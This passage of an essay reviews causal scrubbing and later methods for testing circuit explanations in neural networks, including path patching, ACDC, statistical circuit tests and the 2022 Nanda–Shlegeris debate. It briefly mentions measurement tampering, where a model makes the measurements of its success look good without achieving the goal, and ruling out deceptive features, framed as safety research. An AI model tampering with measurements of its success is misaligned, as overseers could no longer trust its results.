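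Nanda called this a compelling point but doubted the 99% threshold. He expected the important differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to lie in a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right, rather than in a slight improvement everywhere. He also thought clumsy ablations could account for some of the missing performance. For example, mean ablation can disturb the scale of the values that later layers receive, and resampling can introduce strange information. A sceptic replied that the loss might be high because the explanation is wrong.

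If Nanda is right that the differences lie in a few places, the average loss becomes a worse measure of safety. Suppose a dangerous ability matters on one token in 1,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 3. It then lowers the average loss by only 0.003. If the gap in average loss between the simple predictor and the full model is 5, the ability accounts for 0.06% of that gap, so an explanation could recover 99.9% of the performance without covering the ability.

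Nanda's best example of an explained component was a head in GPT-2 small that performs copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's probability. It is one of the negative name-mover heads from the Mary and John circuit. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing restricted the head to copy suppression and found that it kept 77% of its effect on the loss over ordinary text. When they also specified which part of its query mattered, the figure fell to 30–40%. A sceptic did not consider this a complete explanation and thought safety might require "many nines of reliability".

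Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he believed explanations needed to recover 99%. He expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, which would make such a score extremely hard to reach. But he thought researchers would need to cover about 99.9% if they wanted to list every feature in a model to rule out a deceptive one.

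Rohin Shah described the same difficulty in a comment on the dialogue, without drawing Shlegeris's conclusion. Another commenter, johnswentworth, had urged researchers to look for small sets of variables that almost completely determine others. Shah answered that the field already does this, but that in his experience small explanations don't reach 99% of the loss, even for one piece of a model's behaviour.

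### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

The sceptics proposed judging research on a model's internals by its results on practical tasks instead. Shlegeris suggested two such tasks in his review. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and try to make it outperform the weaker one. In measurement tampering detection, they try to tell when a model has made the measurements of its success look good without achieving the real goal.

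A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* proposed a task that would also test the explanation. Researchers would choose something that a large model does much better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and build that explanation into the small model. The explanation would succeed if it closed 80% of the gap between the two models. This would directly address the worry about GPT-4, because abilities the small model already had would not count in the explanation's favor.

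Nanda was also interested in practical tasks, such as finding out why models give false answers or why certain prompts make them ignore their safety training, and using that knowledge to change the models' behaviour. But he didn't think every research project needed a detailed argument for its eventual usefulness. The sceptics agreed that a new field can be worth some investment on weaker grounds, but they wanted researchers to have either a convincing argument that their work would be useful or regular evidence that it was.

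Practical tasks are also limited, because they test only the parts of an explanation that affect the task, and a false explanation may still suggest a change that works. A researcher who wants to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations still needs a way to check the rest of the explanation.

### Path patching

Researchers also developed simpler tests that keep parts of causal scrubbing. Goldowsky-Dill, a co-creator of causal scrubbing, published *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* with MacLeod, Sato and Arora in 2023. In path patching, a hypothesis is only a list of the paths through the network that matter for a behaviour.

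To test the list, a researcher chooses two inputs, x and x′. The paths on the list carry information from x, and all other paths carry information from x′. If the list is complete, the output should be close to the output on x alone. Redwood's experiments on induction heads had already used this simplified form, with two texts in each run.

Like causal scrubbing, path patching resamples activations and treats every path separately, so a researcher can still claim that a head matters to one later head and not to another. It also needs only two inputs per run. But it drops the interpretation graph, so its hypotheses no longer include claims about what the nodes on the important paths compute.

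Suppose, for example, that a researcher studying the earlier network that tests whether z1 or z2 is greater than 3 wrongly thinks that node A tests whether z1 is even. The path from z1 through A matters under this hypothesis too, so the list of paths is the same as for the correct one. Path patching therefore gives both hypotheses the same score.

Causal scrubbing distinguishes them. Under the false hypothesis, A can take its activation on (8, 0, 4) from (2, 7, 1), since 8 and 2 are both even. But 2 is not greater than 3, so A changes from true to false. B is also false on (8, 0, 4), and the network gives the wrong answer.

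If the researcher draws the graph finely enough, path patching can show which parts of the input a node depends on, but not what the node computes from them.

### Automated circuit discovery

Commenting on Redwood's post, Nanda hoped that people could use causal scrubbing to find circuits as well as check them. Someone replied that this was already fairly easy. A researcher can resample each component in turn, note which ones affect performance most, and then search upstream of those for what they depend on. The next commenter looked forward to the first paper about an interesting circuit found entirely this way.

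*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Conmy and colleagues, introduced ACDC, a search algorithm based on a similar idea. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. For each connection into a node, it replaces the activation the connection carries with one from a second prompt, then measures the distance between the resulting output and the full model's. If that distance has grown by less than a fixed threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

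In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence about a war so that the war ended after it began. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and researchers had already identified all 68 by hand.

In the comments on Redwood's post, one of ACDC's creators explained that researchers usually use the two methods at different stages of a project. ACDC searches a model to suggest a hypothesis, while causal scrubbing mainly tests an existing one. Both can be slow, causal scrubbing because of its many paths and ACDC because it has to try many connections.

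ACDC keeps the idea that an unimportant activation should be replaceable by one from another input, but it does not require the researcher to say anything about the remaining nodes. The 68 connections show where information flows when the model completes the date. A person still has to work out what that information is.

The deletion rule also affects how much we can learn from ACDC's result. ACDC compares each deletion with the circuit that remains at that point, so small losses can add up. With a threshold of 0.01, it could delete 50 connections that each increase the distance from the full model by 0.009. The final circuit would be 0.45 away from the full model, even though each deletion was below the threshold.

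Redundancy causes another problem. If either of two heads is enough for a task, ACDC can delete the first without any loss, after which the second looks essential. The circuit will then contain only one of the heads, and the order of the search determines which.

The same ACDC researcher expected later methods to replace this one-by-one search with gradient descent. Gao and colleagues do something similar with individual nodes. Their algorithm learns an on-or-off setting for each node to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. It then rescales and shifts the circuit's final logits, because the circuits are often badly calibrated. A member of the Redwood team had expected such an adjustment to help the scrubbed parenthesis classifier, but Gao and colleagues are not sure it is justified in general.

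### Statistical tests for circuits

Neither path patching nor ACDC settles what score a circuit needs. The circuit hypothesis, as Shi and colleagues (2024) define it in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, is that language models carry out their abilities through small subnetworks. Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on causal scrubbing and ACDC, was one of the co-authors. The group turned the hypothesis into three criteria that a circuit should meet:

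- The circuit should perform as well as the full model. On a randomly chosen input, either should be equally likely to do better.
- The rest of the model should carry no information about the behaviour, so its output should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

Each criterion has a statistical test, and the group also offered less demanding tests that compare a circuit with randomly chosen ones. A circuit that preserves 60% of a model's performance is impressive if random circuits of the same size preserve 5%, but much less so if they preserve 55%. Causal scrubbing has no such comparison, which is one reason its developers did not know what their scores meant.

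Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The circuits deliberately built into a model met the criteria, while those that researchers had found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

Like causal scrubbing, these tests treat a claim about a circuit as having consequences that could prove false. They also assess whether a result could be due to chance. But they treat a circuit as a set of connections, so two researchers who contradict each other about what its nodes represent would get identical results.

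The first test can also miss errors that cancel out. In the example of the sum that is always 2 too high, replacing the last number improves the answer as often as it worsens it.

### What the labels mean

Researchers still make claims about what parts of a network represent, and many now make them about the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a layer's activations. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

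Commenting on Greenblatt and colleagues' work, Lucius Bushnaq gave an example of how such labels can mislead. He imagined a model that draws animals on request. Its first half converts the request into 50 numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws the animal they describe. An autoencoder trained on the second half might find a feature for giraffes, because giraffes have a distinctive combination of numbers. But the second half contains no concept of a giraffe and would draw a unicorn just as well if given the right numbers.

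Sam Marks reported an experiment that partly addresses this concern. If interpretable features came only from patterns in the data, an autoencoder should also find them in a network with random weights. Marks and his collaborators tested this on the MLP layers of a randomly initialized Pythia-70m, a small language model. The most interesting features they found responded to particular tokens, while most of the others activated on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. Features from the trained network looked much better, so training does affect how interpretable the features are. But the experiment doesn't show that the trained network uses each feature as its label suggests.

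Causal scrubbing could test the giraffe label by swapping activations between requests for giraffes. This would expose the mistake only if the dataset included both fat and thin giraffes, because the model would then sometimes draw one of the wrong size and the loss would rise. Path patching and ACDC don't attempt this swap.

### Where the method stands in 2025 and 2026

A search found no research from 2025 or 2026 that runs the full causal scrubbing algorithm on a trained network, though someone may have used it privately or under another name. In 2022, a commenter looked forward to a paper about an interesting circuit found entirely by causal scrubbing, but no such paper seems to exist.

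Surveys nevertheless continue to recommend the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) introduces it as a way to evaluate whether a proposed structure is sufficient to explain a network's behaviour. These surveys show that the method is still well known, but not that researchers still use it.

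Descriptions of causal scrubbing have also become simpler. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, classifies it as a type of ablation study. In its summary, a researcher defines the components responsible for a mechanism, intervenes on the parts of the model outside the hypothesis, and checks that the output stays the same. That description is close to an ordinary circuit test and leaves out the swaps inside the circuit, the part of the method that tests what the components represent.

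Causal scrubbing has probably had more influence through its use of resampling than through the rest of the method. Kousar and Zia credit it with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. Resampling spread more easily because researchers can adopt it without writing an interpretation graph or following every path.

Benchmarks now tend to measure separately what causal scrubbing combined into one number. One from 2025 has two tracks. In the first, researchers find circuits of different sizes, and the benchmark combines the circuits' faithfulness scores into one measure. In the second, researchers locate a variable from a high-level causal model, such as the carried 1 in 12 + 9, in the network. Like causal scrubbing, the second track tests what a part of the network represents, but it tests individual variables and does not score a whole explanation.

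Everyday practice is often simpler still. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) examines how a transformer solves algebra problems through mechanisms such as copying an earlier answer and recognizing an identity element. To find the attention heads involved, the researchers use pairs of sequences that differ in a meaningful way. They insert one head's activation from the first sequence into a run on the second and measure

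P(correct answer with the inserted activation) − P(correct answer without it)

This is the same kind of measurement as the indirect effect in causal tracing. A large difference shows that the head carries relevant information, but identifying that information requires further evidence.

Huang observes that researchers still often zero a single attention head and treat the drop in performance as proof that the head performs some computation. Huang requires correct code, matched controls, and a measure of performance that still has room to fall. A model that already gets nearly everything wrong can't get much worse, so even an essential head may appear to do nothing.

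*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which cites causal scrubbing, takes the statistical approach further. It concerns evaluating causal claims in a way that remains valid no matter when the researcher stops collecting data. Ordinary significance tests do not have this property, because a researcher who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks favourable will find false effects too often.

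### The closest recent attempt

Gao and colleagues come closest to testing both parts of a causal scrubbing hypothesis. They mean-ablated the nodes outside a circuit and tested the simple claim that each node inside it has only two meaningful states.

For every node, they chose two values and a threshold halfway between them. They replaced each activation below the threshold with the lower value and each one above it with the higher value. This should not affect performance on the task if a node only signals whether something is present, such as an open quotation mark, but performance should drop if the exact size of the activation also matters.

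Many circuits survived this change, but the results were noisy and some nodes clearly had more than two states. In a circuit that tracks nested lists in Python code, one node has three states: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The values of other nodes grow steadily through a text, so that the model pays more attention to recent tokens. Gao and colleagues conclude that their models can meet this part of the standard on some tasks but not consistently.

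The test is stricter than the corresponding step in causal scrubbing because it removes all variation within each state, whereas causal scrubbing swaps in another activation that the network actually produced. It is also weaker, because it doesn't check the label. A node with exactly two states could pass even if the researcher is completely wrong about what switches it between them.

One of the circuits also passed the kind of practical test that the sceptics wanted. The circuit for nested lists detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realized that a longer text should dilute the signal, since an opening bracket contributes a tenth of the average in a text of 10 tokens but only a hundredth in a text of 100. They therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. The model did fail on them, and so did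 ordinary models of similar ability, which had not been trained to have simple circuits.

This success supports the view that an explanation can be useful without meeting the full standard of causal scrubbing. The researchers achieved it on a small model they had designed to be easy to interpret, and they spent about a day analysing each of the three circuits by hand.

### A more modest aim

Nanda's hopes for mechanistic interpretability have changed since he commented on Redwood's post. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he had once hoped the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but now saw it as one useful tool among many for AI safety. He had gone from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

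This brings him closer to Shlegeris's view of what researchers can achieve, but not to his view of whether they should continue. It also makes a demanding test of complete explanations less important, because a tool can help detect a problem without explaining the whole model.

Researchers still care about faithfulness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a faithful circuit as one that is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and recent papers pay more attention to controls and chance results than many did in 2022. But the same survey reports that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. That percentage is not comparable with loss recovered. Still, the kind of incomplete explanation that persuaded Redwood to stop is now considered normal in the field.
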